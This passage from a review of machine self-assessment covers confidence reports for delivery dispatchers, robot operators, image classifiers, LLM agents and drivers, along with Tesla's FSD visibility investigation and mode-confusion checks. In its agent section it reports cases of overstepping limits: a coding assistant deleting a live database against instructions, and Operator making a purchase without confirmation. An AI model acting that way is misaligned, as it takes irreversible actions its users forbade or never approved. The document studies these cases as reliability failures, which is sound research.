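Israelsen and colleagues describe a trial in which 255 people recruited online supervised a simulation of the doughnut truck. Each person saw randomly generated maps with different starting points for the truck and the gang, and approved or cancelled each delivery. Some received FaMSeC's outcome report, its solver report or both, translated into words, while a control group received neither.

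Supervisors earned money for approved deliveries that succeeded. They paid a heavy penalty if the gang caught the truck and a light one if they cancelled. If, for example, a success earns 1 point, a capture loses 2 and a cancellation loses 0.25, approving is worthwhile when the chance of success is above about 58%. A supervisor who sees only a word such as "fair" has to work out whether it means a chance above or below that threshold.

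The group with both reports completed significantly more deliveries on average than the other groups. It is less clear why the solver report helped, since supervisors could only approve or cancel and could not give the software more time to plan. They may have used it to decide how much to trust the outcome report.

Supervisors with both reports also trusted the truck slightly more. The researchers interpret the small increase as a sign of reasonable calibration, since the deliveries were difficult and did not justify a large one. That is plausible, but average trust would also rise slightly if supervisors trusted the truck a little more on every map, including the hopeless ones. Comparing trust on easy and hard maps would be a better test of calibration.

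### Robot operators who can take the controls

A robot operator can also do part of the job by hand. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) had 155 people guide a simulated robot across a grid 31 squares long and 8 wide. The map was dark except for areas the robot had explored or could currently sense. Driving into a crater ended the task, and patches of debris could knock the robot off course when it was driving itself. Operators could switch between manual and automatic control at any time, or abort.

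Before some tasks, a line above the map showed the robot's confidence at one of five levels from "very bad" to "very good", for example "the green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal". The level came from 100 simulated runs using FaMSeC's outcome assessment for some operators and was picked at random for the others. Every operator also did some tasks without a report.

Operators began each task with 5 points. They lost all 5 if the robot failed, 3 if they aborted, and 0.1 for each manual move. An operator who aborted immediately therefore kept 2 points, as did one who drove the robot 30 squares to the goal by hand. Letting the robot drive itself earned more than 2 points on average if its chance of success was above 40%.

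Failures were significantly less common with genuine reports than with none. Aborts became more common, so some of the benefit came from giving up on tasks that would otherwise have ended in a crater, which saved the robot but did not get it to the goal. The robot's driving ability affected outcomes more than the reports did.

The reports also influenced who drove. Conlon and colleagues measured this with the control proportion:

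$$\text{control proportion} = \frac{a_{\text{robot}} - a_{\text{operator}}}{a_{\text{robot}} + a_{\text{operator}}}$$

Here each *a* is the number of moves made by the robot or the operator. If the robot makes 24 moves and the operator makes 8, the result is 0.5. A value of +1 means the robot made all the moves, and −1 means the operator did.

Operators drove significantly more after "bad" or "very bad" reports than after "fair" or better ones. This cutoff was roughly right, because the instructions defined "fair" as an equal chance of exceeding or falling short of expectations, which is a little above the 40% needed to justify automatic control.

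However, operators tended to follow the reports even when they were random. They could see little of the map and had only a few tasks to learn from, so they had little chance of noticing. Informative reports improved their choice of autonomy level, but random ones presumably worsened it.

Operators' trust ratings rose only slightly with genuine reports, and the increase was not statistically significant. They gave much higher ratings to a robot that drove well than to one that made half its moves at random. The researchers suggest that their questionnaire measured trust in the robot's driving more than trust in its self-assessments. *‘I’m Confident This Will End Poorly’* (2022), a second paper by the same researchers on an online navigation study, reports increased trust, better performance and better-informed choices of autonomy level.

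### Reports after a surprise

In *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024) ran their surprise-triggered method on a wheeled robot in a laboratory so that it could update its report partway through a task. In ten demonstrations, they placed a cardboard box in the robot's path. The robot stopped, made a new forecast and reported "very bad confidence" in reaching its goal. The supervisor drove it around the box and returned control. The robot then reassessed itself, reported "very good confidence" and finished the journey.

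The second report is useful because an operator who has taken over also needs to know when to hand control back. Most driver alerts only signal when to take control, and the driver has to judge when it is safe to turn the automation on again.

Israelsen and colleagues cite this work alongside their trials with participants, but the supervisor in all ten runs was Conlon, who had helped design the system and knew about the box. The demonstrations show that the reports can arrive in time to prompt a change of control, but not how an ordinary operator would respond, and nobody measured trust.

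Time is also a constraint. In the simulation tests, checking for a surprise took 0.003 seconds, but a new forecast took 46 seconds on average because the software had to simulate the rest of the journey ten times. A robot stopped in front of a box can wait that long, but a car at 70 miles per hour would travel about 1.4 kilometres in that time.

### An image classifier that asks for help

People may respond differently to two machines that do a task equally well if one assesses itself well and the other badly. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (2025), from HRL Laboratories, tested this with two image classifiers that were both right 80% of the time. One used the probability it gave its chosen label as its confidence, while the other had a second network trained to predict whether the label was correct.

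Participants saw 50 images with each classifier. For each image, the classifier indicated whether it needed assistance, and the participant had five seconds to decide whether to supply the label. The screen then showed the classifier's own label and its confidence, and the participant rated their trust in the classifier. Trust was about 40% higher with the trained self-assessment, and team performance was 5% better.

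Each of the two rounds had only eight participants, so these figures are uncertain. The pictures were also clear photographs of things like cats and ships, so the classifier's mistakes were easy to see. Still, the result suggests a reason an earlier experiment found no increase in trust when people saw a classifier's confidence. That experiment used the ordinary label probabilities, which are often unreliable.

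In the first round, the classifier also asked for help more or less often depending on what participants did. At first it asked whenever its confidence was below 50%. The threshold fell by five points each time a participant ignored a request and rose by five each time one stepped in without being asked. This may reduce annoyance, but a supervisor who is too busy to respond to justified requests will also receive fewer of them.

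### Software agents and their own forecasts

Software agents built on language models carry out multi-step tasks such as changing code or managing a database. The person who delegates the work may not watch any of it, and mistakes can be serious. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites two examples. Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

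An agent can estimate its chance of success, but users need to know how good those estimates are. Rabanser and colleagues score them for calibration, discrimination and overall accuracy. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure. They measure overall accuracy as 1 minus the Brier score, so higher is better.

Suppose three agents each attempt ten tasks and complete six.

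| Stated confidence | Calibration | Discrimination | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 60% on every task | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| 80% on the six successes, 20% on the four failures | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

Ties count as half in the discrimination score. The second agent is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts do not help a user decide which results to check. The third is less well calibrated, but a user who checked only the results it rated below 50% would catch every failure. The first agent's score of 0.67 is lower than the 0.75 an agent would score if it always forecast 50%.

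Forecasts are harder to interpret for long tasks. An agent with a 99% chance of getting each of 50 steps right has only about a 61% chance of completing the task, if its mistakes are independent and it can't fix them. A user who sees "99% confident" beside each step could easily overestimate the chance that the whole task will succeed. An agent that tests its work and corrects mistakes could do much better, so multiplying the probabilities of the steps may give too low an estimate.

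Rabanser and colleagues evaluated 15 models on two sets of tasks and found that overall reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, although the models had become more capable. They say research is most urgently needed on predictability, which includes the accuracy of stated confidence, and on consistency, meaning whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. Newer models have come out since the evaluation, but greater capability will not necessarily make them better at forecasting their own failures.

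### Measured reliability in place of stated confidence

Another option is to show users how reliably an agent has performed in tests instead of asking the agent how confident it is. Most published tests report only an average success rate, which hides differences that matter to someone delegating work. Rabanser and colleagues therefore run each task several times and score the consistency of its outcomes as

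$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat p_t - 1)^2$$

where *T* is the number of tasks and *p̂_t* is the share of runs in which the agent completed task *t*. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

Two agents can both succeed in 50% of runs but differ in consistency. One always completes the same half of the tasks and always fails the rest, so its consistency is 1. The other has an even chance on every task, so its consistency is 0. A user can learn which tasks to give the first agent, but can't predict whether the second will succeed on any given task.

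The researchers also test robustness by rewording instructions, changing data formats or making tools fail. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time with the original instructions and 60% with reworded ones, it scores 0.75 for robustness to wording. Such a test could show users that success depends on how they phrase a request, which the agent itself may not detect.

Measured reliability has the advantage that an agent cannot raise it by sounding sure. But in McGuirl and Sarter's experiment, pilots who knew only the aid's overall reliability did worse than those who saw its confidence change. Reporting reliability separately for each kind of task would help, provided the user's task resembles those in the tests.

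Narrower figures also require more testing. An agent that succeeds in all 20 trial runs of a task could still fail nearly 14% of the time, at the 95% confidence limit. A developer who changed the underlying model would have to repeat the runs, since the old figures might no longer apply.

A display could combine an agent's stated confidence with its test record. For example, it could show that the agent is 90% confident and that, in tests on similar tasks, it succeeded 65% of the time when it reported that confidence. The stated confidence would still help distinguish between tasks, and the test record would show how overconfident the agent tends to be. This would not help much with an agent that reports 90% confidence on every task.

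### When a wrong report comes to light

A supervisor can correct for a misleading report only after discovering that it misleads, and the settings differ greatly in how soon that happens.

| Supervisor | When the report arrives | Whether the supervisor can check it | When an error becomes apparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot with an icing aid | Throughout the approach | Partly, from how the aircraft handles | Usually within seconds |
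| Delivery dispatcher | Before the trip | Only against the map | At the end of an approved trip |
| Robot operator | Before the task or after a surprise | Partly, from the map or camera | During the task, if the robot keeps control |
| Person helping an image classifier | With each image | Yes, at a glance | Immediately |
| User of a software agent | Before, during or after the work | Yes, but checking may take hours | Minutes to months later, or never |

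The pilots had the least time, but quick feedback allowed them to reverse a response that was not working. Someone who delegates coding to an agent has plenty of time to check the code, but checking may take long enough to cancel the benefit of delegating. If the code contains a rare fault, the user may keep trusting the agent's reports until the fault causes damage.

Excessive caution can also persist for much longer than excessive confidence, because supervisors may get feedback on only one kind of error. A dispatcher who approves a trip after an overconfident report finds out when the gang catches the truck, but one who cancels after an underconfident report never learns that the truck would have arrived. Similarly, a robot operator who takes over unnecessarily never learns that the robot could have managed alone.

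One remedy is to check a random sample of cases, regardless of the reported confidence. Suppose an agent reports 95% confidence in each of 200 completed tasks. A user who inspects 20 of them should find about one failure if the reported confidence is accurate and about five if the true success rate is 75%. To detect underconfidence, the supervisor has to let the machine attempt some tasks it is predicted to fail. This is reasonable for a draft document or a simulated truck, but much less so for a robot near a crater.

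## Over-reliance on the confidence signal

A driver with a confidence display can check both the road and the display. The display is quicker to check and usually right, so the driver may gradually stop watching the road. After enough uneventful journeys, the driver may become complacent about the display too, and wait for an alarm instead of checking it.

The driver may then miss a fall in the reading. The automation may also fail while the reading is still high. If the readings are too high in general, a driver who follows them closely will take too many risks. A brighter light or a vibrating seat can help the driver notice a change in the reading, but neither helps if the reading doesn't change.

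### Missed changes

In *Design Implications of Drivers’ Engagement with Secondary Activities During Highly-Automated Driving*, Large, Burnett and colleagues had six drivers make the same 30-minute simulated motorway journey on five consecutive weekdays. The drivers did not have to watch the road, and they brought whatever they would want to use on such a commute. They read, watched films and browsed the web, and at least one did some personal grooming. A tablet in the centre console showed a "health-bar", which shrank and changed from green through amber to red as the system's condition got worse.

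On the fourth day, the car ran into heavy fog about 20 minutes into the journey. The bar quickly shrank into the red, and shortly afterwards an alarm gave drivers five seconds to take over. Two of them, one reading an article and the other watching a film, missed the change in the bar and noticed only the alarm. Another driver saw the bar turn red and put both hands on the wheel in preparation.

Two of the six drivers missed the change, but with so small a sample, the true share who would miss such a change could be anywhere from about 4% to 78%. More usefully, the drivers who reported the most trust tended to look at the bar least. A visual display is therefore likely to fail first for the drivers who most need it.

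The drivers also had good reason to ignore the bar. On the first three days it had moved at random between green and amber without consequence, and amber officially meant a minor problem that needed no action. A driver who had learned that the bar's movements were unimportant could easily miss the one that mattered, much as people ignore an alarm after many false ones.

The health-bar was also poorly positioned. Several drivers leaned a magazine or tablet against the steering wheel, which kept the road near their line of sight but left the health-bar off to one side.

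These two drivers lost their advance notice by missing the bar, but they still got the alarm, which reached everyone. The notice would have been valuable, since Large and colleagues describe drivers hurriedly getting rid of their devices and returning to a driving position, which uses up a good part of five seconds.

### Failures while the reading is high

A confidence display can make drivers safer if its reading falls before the automation fails, but less safe if the reading stays high. Suppose that without a display, drivers crash in 20% of automation failures. With a display, they crash in only 5% of the failures that follow a fall in the reading, because they are ready, but in 60% of those that occur while the reading is high, because they have stopped watching. The table applies these invented percentages to 100 failures.

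| | No display | Reading falls before 90 failures | Reading falls before 60 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes after a fall in the reading | – | 4.5 | 3 |
| Crashes with no fall in the reading | 20 | 6 | 24 |
| Total crashes | 20 | 10.5 | 27 |

With these figures, the display does more harm than good if it detects fewer than about 73% of failures in advance. Researchers would not discover the 60% from experiments in which the reading falls before every failure.

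Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond mere take-over requests*, came close to testing this. Their 41 participants did a visual task in a simulated automated car as it approached pedestrian crossings. In one drive, 12 seconds before each crossing, they got a monitoring request, a prompt to watch the road. If pedestrians were crossing, a takeover request followed 7 seconds later, about 5 seconds before the car would reach them. In another drive, participants got only the takeover request.

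Participants looked up at the road when the monitoring request came, responded to the takeover request sooner and kept a longer minimum time to collision. They also reported less workload and more trust.

In a third drive, participants got the usual monitoring request and there were pedestrians on the crossing, but no takeover request followed. Participants responded later than when they got both requests, and their minimum time to collision was shorter. Although they had been asked to watch and had learned to look up, at least some of them seem to have waited for the takeover request before acting on what they saw. Hopkins's drivers similarly left their hands off the wheel until they heard the beep.

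This shows that looking at a hazard is not enough if the driver believes the car will announce when action is needed. By the third drive, participants had good reason to believe this, because the car had always done so. The result does not show that the monitoring request left drivers worse off than no signal would have. Without a signal, many would still have been looking at the visual task when the car reached the pedestrians.

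Drivers may also be late to notice a failure that comes without an alert. In a simulator experiment on such failures, all the drivers eventually noticed and took over, but those with an extra visual task took longer and left their lane more often. A late takeover is good enough on an empty road but may not be in traffic.

### Readings that are always too high

An overconfident signal is harder to spot than a random one. Nearly every journey goes well, so an inflated confidence report nearly always seems right, while a random report will sometimes plainly contradict the map. Even random signals can go unnoticed, since the robot operators in Conlon and colleagues' experiment tended to follow confidence reports that the researchers had picked at random.

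Good reasoning offers no protection, and may even make things worse. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, studied how drivers decide whether to follow a car's suggestions when they know how often it is right. They compared the drivers' choices with the best available choice, which they worked out from expected gains. In simplified form, the expected gain from following a suggestion is

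$$G = p\,G_{\text{right}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{wrong}}$$

where *p* is the system's accuracy and each *G* is what the driver stands to gain or lose if the suggestion is right or wrong. The researchers asked 315 people to rate such gains and losses for choosing a route, overtaking and avoiding a collision.

Suppose a car suggests overtaking, and the driver would gain 2 points if the suggestion is right, lose 10 if it is wrong, and gain nothing by staying behind. Overtaking is worthwhile if the car is right more than about 83% of the time. If the car reports 90% confidence, the driver expects to gain 0.8 points and overtakes. But if the car is actually right only 75% of the time, overtaking loses 1 point on average, so a driver who ignored the reported confidence and stayed behind would do better than one who used it correctly.

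In the researchers' simulator experiment with 54 people, drivers who had more than about 3.5 seconds to decide used accuracy sensibly, and their choices were close to the best available. In a further experiment with less time, people tended to choose the cautious option whatever the car suggested. An inflated accuracy figure is therefore probably most dangerous in decisions that drivers have time to think about, such as whether to start watching a film.

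Drivers can't easily discover the problem from their own experience. A display's top reading might imply one failure every 10,000 kilometres when the true rate is one every 2,000. A commuter who drives 40 kilometres a day at that reading covers 2,000 kilometres in ten working weeks. If failures occur at random, 37% of such commuters will have seen none by then, compared with 82% if the display were accurate. Ten weeks without a failure is therefore only weak evidence that the display is accurate, and the failure that corrects the commuter's view might be a crash.

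A display can also show too little confidence, and drivers may then discount its readings as they do frequent false alarms. Such a display at least leads drivers to check too much at first, although Large's health-bar study suggests this may not last beyond a few days.

### Tesla's warnings about poor visibility

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, is investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a deployed system that is supposed to detect when its view of the road is poor. FSD steers, brakes and accelerates under the driver's supervision, and relies on cameras alone to perceive the road. When Tesla began to stop using radar in mid-2021, it introduced software to detect when conditions such as glare had degraded the cameras' view, and to warn the driver.

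NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) raises the concern that Tesla's FSD fails to detect poor visibility or to warn drivers appropriately. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to NHTSA revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

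The investigation began in October 2024, after four crash reports. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles. *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (Chakraborty, 2026) describes this upgrade as a required step before the agency can seek a recall. By then NHTSA had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, and it listed six more incidents to analyse.

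Tesla reported the November 2023 fatal crash on 27 June 2024 and began work on an update to the detection software the next day. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. NHTSA notes that Tesla has also announced a way of processing camera data that Tesla says eliminates the effect of glare. In March, however, the agency did not know when Tesla had deployed this update or in which cars.

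In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent on 2 July, NHTSA asks Tesla about many of the design choices behind a confidence signal. The agency requests the confidence value that triggers each alert, the time the system takes to recognise poor visibility and then warn the driver, and counts of correct, false and missed detections. It also asks what changes Tesla made to reduce false detections, and whether those changes caused the system to miss real ones.

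According to the letter, a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA has asked why. There might be a good reason, such as too many false alarms. But without the chime, a driver looking away from the screen may miss the alert, and the experiments by Large and Hopkins both suggest that many drivers rely on the sound.

The letter also asks Tesla to assess the expectation gap in poor visibility, meaning how well owners' expectations match what the system can do. It lists 15 public statements for Tesla to justify or correct. One is Elon Musk's post that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", a reply to someone who had said it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. A driver who believes that statement is likely to treat a yellow warning as minor. A company's advertising can in effect be another overconfident signal, one that drivers see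 long before they see any signal from the car.

The letter gave Tesla until 12 August 2026 to respond. At that stage the investigation was still open, and NHTSA was calling the defect "alleged" and had not required a recall for it.

Nine crashes among millions of vehicles can't show how often the warnings work, because when a warning comes in time there is usually no crash to report. Tesla also described limitations in its data and labelling that prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes these could have led to under-reporting. The documents don't establish where the drivers were looking. The agency says only that they may have been unaware that conditions had impaired the system, or that they were responsible for intervening. The case is strong evidence that a deployed system can warn too late, but weaker evidence that its drivers had come to depend on the warning.

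### Use over several days

In Large's six-driver experiment, over-reliance was present from the first day. Trust ratings started high and stayed high all week, and drivers settled into their other activities soon after switching on the automation.

A larger experiment found the same. Large, Burnett and colleagues, in *A Longitudinal Simulator Study to Explore Drivers’ Behaviour*, had 49 drivers make a commute-style journey on five consecutive days, with Level 3 automation for part of the route. The car had interfaces designed to keep them aware of what was happening. Drivers trusted the automation highly from the outset, let it drive whenever it was available and turned to their own activities. This is what Level 3 allows, so it isn't misuse. It does mean that a designer can't count on a cautious early period in which drivers will study the display and learn its meaning. (A simulator can't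 hurt anyone, so people may be warier in their own cars.)

Repeated exposure to uncertainty information can also raise trust. In *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction* (Jansen, Colley and colleagues, 2025), 50 people watched videos of real drives every morning and evening for three days. Coloured overlays marked the vehicles, pedestrians and signs that a neural network had detected, and icons above pedestrians showed whether it predicted they would cross. Viewers could see the network's uncertainty mostly in its mistakes, such as a badly fitting outline or a cyclist marked as a pedestrian.

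Trust and perceived safety rose over the three days and were higher in the evening sessions. Participants had mixed reactions to the network's inconsistent detections and predictions of pedestrians, and they wanted a way to intervene. The software was apparently no better on the third day than on the first, so the rise probably came from familiarity. Participants may have started with too little trust, which familiarity then corrected. But the same rise would be a warning sign in a driver who had to supervise the car. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities, because the car was supposed to handle everything and participants, as passengers, never had to take over.

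Attention can also fade within a single drive. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), people watched for hazards from a simulated automated car for 40 minutes. They detected fewer hazards and reacted more slowly as time went on, even though watching was their only task. A driver who decides to ignore the display and watch the road may therefore not stay attentive for long.

*Is partially automated driving a bad idea* used video of drivers in a Tesla with Autopilot on real roads and found behaviour that suggested complacency and too much trust. It describes the danger at Level 2 as a slide from monitoring the car to not driving at all, encouraged by the car's apparent reliability. These drivers had no graded confidence display, so the findings concern trust in the automation rather than in a confidence signal.

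Three to five days is also short compared with the years people own a car. A useful field trial would give some owners a confidence display and others none, track both groups' gaze for at least several months, and check whether owners with the display still respond when the confidence reading falls. It would also need enough drivers to include some failures at high confidence readings, because a good system would rarely produce them.

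### Teaching drivers about limits and failures

The simplest remedy is to tell drivers what the system can't do. Hopkins's experiment suggests that this helps little by itself, since few drivers without a display or takeover request acted in time, even for failures they had learned about in training. Zhang and colleagues also cite an experiment by Boelhouwer and colleagues in which giving drivers a system manual did not help them with takeovers.

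Teaching drivers about the signal itself may be more promising, since designers have often explained it badly. Large's participants heard only that the health-bar showed the system's overall status, not which problems would make it fall. A driver who knows that a display responds to fog but can't detect a misread road layout has a specific reason to keep watching at junctions. This benefit is plausible but still needs testing.

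Experiencing a failure may teach people more than hearing about one, but what they learn depends on the failure. After the emergency in the fog, two of the drivers in Large and colleagues' study trusted the system much less, because they took the handover as a sign of incompetence. Three others trusted it more, because they took the handover as proof that the car could detect its own limits (the sixth driver missed the last session). Large and colleagues worry that this attitude will lead drivers to spend more time on other activities, making it harder for them to regain awareness of the road.

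Both interpretations make some sense, but the second is a problem for using practice emergencies to correct over-reliance. If the car announces every practice failure, drivers learn to expect a warning. Training against over-reliance would have to include failures with a high confidence reading and no alarm. The third drive in Lu and colleagues' experiment could be a model for this training. The next step would be to test whether drivers trained this way act sooner the next time a takeover request fails to come, and whether they still do so a month later. The training belongs in a simulator or on a test track, because silent failures would be too dangerous to stage on the motorway.

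### Monitoring the driver

A camera that tracks the driver's eyes can prompt someone who has looked away for too long. Because the prompt doesn't depend on the car's estimate of its own competence, it can bring the driver's eyes back to the road before a failure the car hasn't predicted.

Prompting changes where people look, as Gerber and colleagues found when they interrupted drivers' videos, but they based the interruptions on the uncertainty of the scene and not on what the driver was doing. Zhang and colleagues came closer to monitoring the driver, using voice alerts that became more urgent the further the driver's choices were from the best ones. Drivers made better choices but with more mental effort, and only eight people took part.

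Eye tracking can't establish that a driver is paying attention. The people whose hazard detection declined over 40 minutes had been asked only to watch, and Lu's participants looked at the road and still waited. So monitoring works much better on a driver who is reading than on one who sees the hazard and expects the car to deal with it.

Relaxing driver monitoring when confidence is high would mean fewer prompts for drivers, but the monitoring would no longer be independent of the confidence signal. Suppose the signal misses 10% of the car's failures, and monitoring fails to keep the driver attentive 20% of the time. If the two are independent, neither safeguard works in 2% of the car's failures. If the car turns monitoring off whenever confidence is high, that rises to 10%, because monitoring is off in every case the signal misses.

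### Checking the signal against its record

One driver may need months to notice that a display is overconfident, but a carmaker could notice in a day. If 100,000 cars each cover 40 kilometres a day at the top reading in the earlier example, the carmaker would see about 400 failures a day with an accurate display and about 2,000 with the overconfident one. The company could then correct the readings, or show drivers how often the car had failed at each level.

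Pagliarani and colleagues propose a stricter test for robots, which would also suit a car. Before each action, the robot predicts a pessimistic limit for its safety margin. The real margin should fall below this limit in no more than, for example, 5% of trials. In 200 trials, about ten breaches would be acceptable, while 40 would show that the robot was overconfident. They also want the robot to act only if the limit is positive, and otherwise to switch to a fallback. For a car, that could mean slowing down in fog without waiting for the driver to respond to a display. This is a good way to reduce dependence on the supervisor, but it relies on the same estimate, so it won't help with a failure the car doesn't predict.

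Less evidence supports showing the record to drivers. Zhang's participants used an accuracy figure well when they had time, which suggests showing the record before a journey or during a quiet stretch rather than with a takeover request. McGuirl and Sarter's pilots did better with continually updated confidence than with an overall reliability figure, so the record should supplement the current reading. It should also be specific. "At this reading in fog, drivers had to step in once every 300 kilometres" is more useful to a driver than an average over all weather conditions.

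Drivers may also need a way to confirm what they are shown. Jansen and colleagues cite Woide and colleagues, who found that a display of detected vehicles built trust only when people could check it against what they saw on the road. A driver can't check a fleet's record this way, so its credibility would depend on who compiled it.

Compiling the record is difficult because the company has to recognise failures, including silent ones, and NHTSA's documents suggest that Tesla could not consistently identify even its crashes. A record that counted only announced failures would make an overconfident display look accurate. The record would also have gaps at low confidence readings, because drivers often take over before anyone can tell whether the car would have failed. It should be more complete at high readings, where drivers mostly let the car continue and overconfidence does the most damage.

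## Whether a confidence signal reduces or adds mode confusion

Even an accurate confidence display can mislead a driver who misunderstands how its readings relate to what the car will do next. Engineers can look for such misunderstandings before anyone drives the car by adding the display to the models they already use to find mode confusion.

### Two state machines and a search

Rushby's computer search for mode confusion compares two state machines, one for the automation and one for its user's beliefs. A state machine lists the conditions a system can be in and the events that move it from one to another.

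The main example comes from a NASA simulator study of airline crews. A captain cleared to climb to 5,000 feet armed the autopilot's altitude capture, which should level the aircraft off at that height. Near 5,000 feet, the autopilot switched to a levelling-off mode and disarmed the capture. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb. This cancelled the levelling-off mode, and with the capture disarmed, nothing was left to stop the climb. The captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

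In the belief model, the capture stays armed until the aircraft reaches the chosen height or the pilot disarms it. The search found the captain's sequence in a quarter of a second. Rushby then tried a repair proposed by Leveson and Palmer, but the search found that it created a new mismatch. Correcting that mismatch revealed a third. After one more change, the two models matched in all seven states the system could reach.

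Rushby also tested a light that showed whether the capture was armed. The simulated pilot sometimes misremembered this, but checked the light before every action. The search found no action with a surprising result when the autopilot ignored the capture button while levelling off, so the light could compensate for the pilot's bad memory. It could not prevent surprises if the autopilot responded to the button during levelling off.

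A poor display can make accurate prediction impossible, and Rushby cites Degani and Heymann's description of an autopilot with this fault. To avoid it, any two states that look the same to the user must lead to the same mode after the same event. One way to write this is

$$d(s) = d(s') \;\Rightarrow\; m(\delta(s,e)) = m(\delta(s',e))$$

Here *s* and *s′* are any two states the system can reach, *d* is what the user sees, *δ(s,e)* is the state that follows event *e*, and *m* is the mode in that state.

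### Lane centring with and without a display

Suppose a lane-centring system computes its confidence once a second, on a scale from 0 to 100. The system is active at 40 or above and drops to standby below that, leaving the driver to steer until confidence recovers. To keep the search small, we can reduce confidence to three levels: high (70 or more), medium (40 to 69) and low (below 40). Assume confidence moves one level at a time.

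Without a confidence display, the driver sees only a light showing whether lane centring is active, and it looks the same at high and medium confidence. But the car keeps steering after confidence falls from high and stops steering after it falls from medium, so the driver cannot predict from the light what the car will do when confidence falls. A driver who expects an active system to keep steering will be wrong when confidence falls from medium.

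The light changes when the system drops to standby, but that may be too late. In Rushby's example, a pilot can be briefly wrong about the mode without harm, provided the pilot checks the light before acting. A driver has to act because the mode has changed, so being wrong about it is dangerous immediately.

A display that shows the three levels removes the mismatch for a driver who knows what they mean. The driver can predict that one fall from high will leave lane centring on and one fall from medium will turn it off. The driver still doesn't know when the next fall will come, and has to be ready to steer for as long as the display shows medium.

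This works only because the lowest level on the display begins exactly at the threshold. If it began at 30, "medium" could mean that the car is steering with confidence at 45 or that it has stopped steering with confidence at 35.

### A lagging display and an unmeasured failure

Confidence that hovers around a boundary would make the display flicker, so a designer might show the average of the last four readings. If the threshold still uses the latest reading, then when confidence starts to fall from a steady 80, the display will show a higher value than the one being compared with the threshold.

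| Second | Latest reading | Lane centring | Average of last four | Display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | Active | 80 | High |
| 1 | 60 | Active | 75 | High |
| 2 | 50 | Active | 68 | Medium |
| 3 | 35 | Standby | 56 | Medium |
| 4 | 30 | Standby | 44 | Medium |
| 5 | 30 | Standby | 36 | Low |

The confidence display still shows "medium" for two seconds after the car has stopped steering. At 70 miles per hour, the car covers more than 60 metres in that time. The mode light would correctly show "standby", but a driver who has learned to rely on the confidence display may not look at the light.

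Some repairs cause new problems, as they did with the altitude capture. If the threshold used the average too, it would match the display, but the car would keep steering for two seconds at a confidence its designers considered too low. Another way to prevent rapid switching is to have lane centring disengage below 40 and resume only above 55. At a reading of 50, the display would then show medium whether lane centring was active or on standby.

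A safer choice is to display the lower of the latest reading and the average. The display would then never show medium while lane centring was on standby. It might show low for a second or so after the car had resumed steering, but a driver who keeps steering a moment too long is in much less danger than one who doesn't steer at all.

The other mismatch arises when the car loses its lane for a reason that the confidence estimate doesn't measure. Suppose the estimate depends on how clearly the camera detects a line, and roadworks have left an old line that is brighter than the new one. Confidence is then high, and lane centring stays active while the car follows the old line out of its lane. The driver knows that lane centring is active but takes high confidence to mean that the car will stay in its lane, a mistake the driver might not have made without the display.

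The search can find this mismatch only if the analyst's model of the automation includes whether the car is following the right line. The next table covers every combination of actual and displayed confidence, and its last row is for the case where the car is following the wrong line. The table applies to a driver who looks only at the confidence display.

| Actual confidence | Display | Lane centring | What the driver believes | Do belief and behaviour agree? |
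|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Active | The car is steering and one fall won't stop it | Yes |
| Medium | Medium | Active | The car is steering but one fall will stop it | Yes |
| Low | Low | Standby | The driver must steer | Yes |
| Medium | High | Active | The car is steering and one fall won't stop it | For now, but the next fall will stop it |
| High | Medium | Active | The car is steering but one fall will stop it | For now, but the next fall won't stop it |
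| Medium or high | Low | Active | The driver must steer | No: the car is steering too |
| Low | Medium or high | Standby | The car is steering | **No: nobody is steering** |
| Medium or high, but on the wrong line | Same as actual | Active | The car is keeping its lane | **No: the car is leaving its lane** |

Showing the latest reading without smoothing would remove all the mismatches except the last, which no change to the display's timing or levels can fix.

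A search like this shows that a mismatch can occur but not how long it lasts. Duration matters a lot for a lagging display, because a mismatch of a tenth of a second is probably harmless but one of two seconds may not be. Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013), in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, combine the search with a simulation that models time, so that designers can find out early in development what might surprise pilots. The same combination could suit a confidence display.

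### When the signal closes the gap

A confidence signal prevents surprises about lane centring only if the driver can reliably predict the next mode change from it. The driver cannot do this if the signal lags, if a boundary is badly placed, or if the system can drop out for reasons the signal does not reflect. For example, some lane-centring systems stop steering in sharp bends because the sideways acceleration is too great, even when the camera sees the lane perfectly. If the display shows only the camera's confidence, the driver will see a high reading just before the system drops out.

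Gaps between what a system does and what it displays may be common. In *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, Byrnes and Sturton (2019) searched a system's specification and found 52 transitions that broke at least one of their rules for communicating the system's internal state to its driver. The count doesn't show how often drivers would encounter these transitions or how many would matter on the road.

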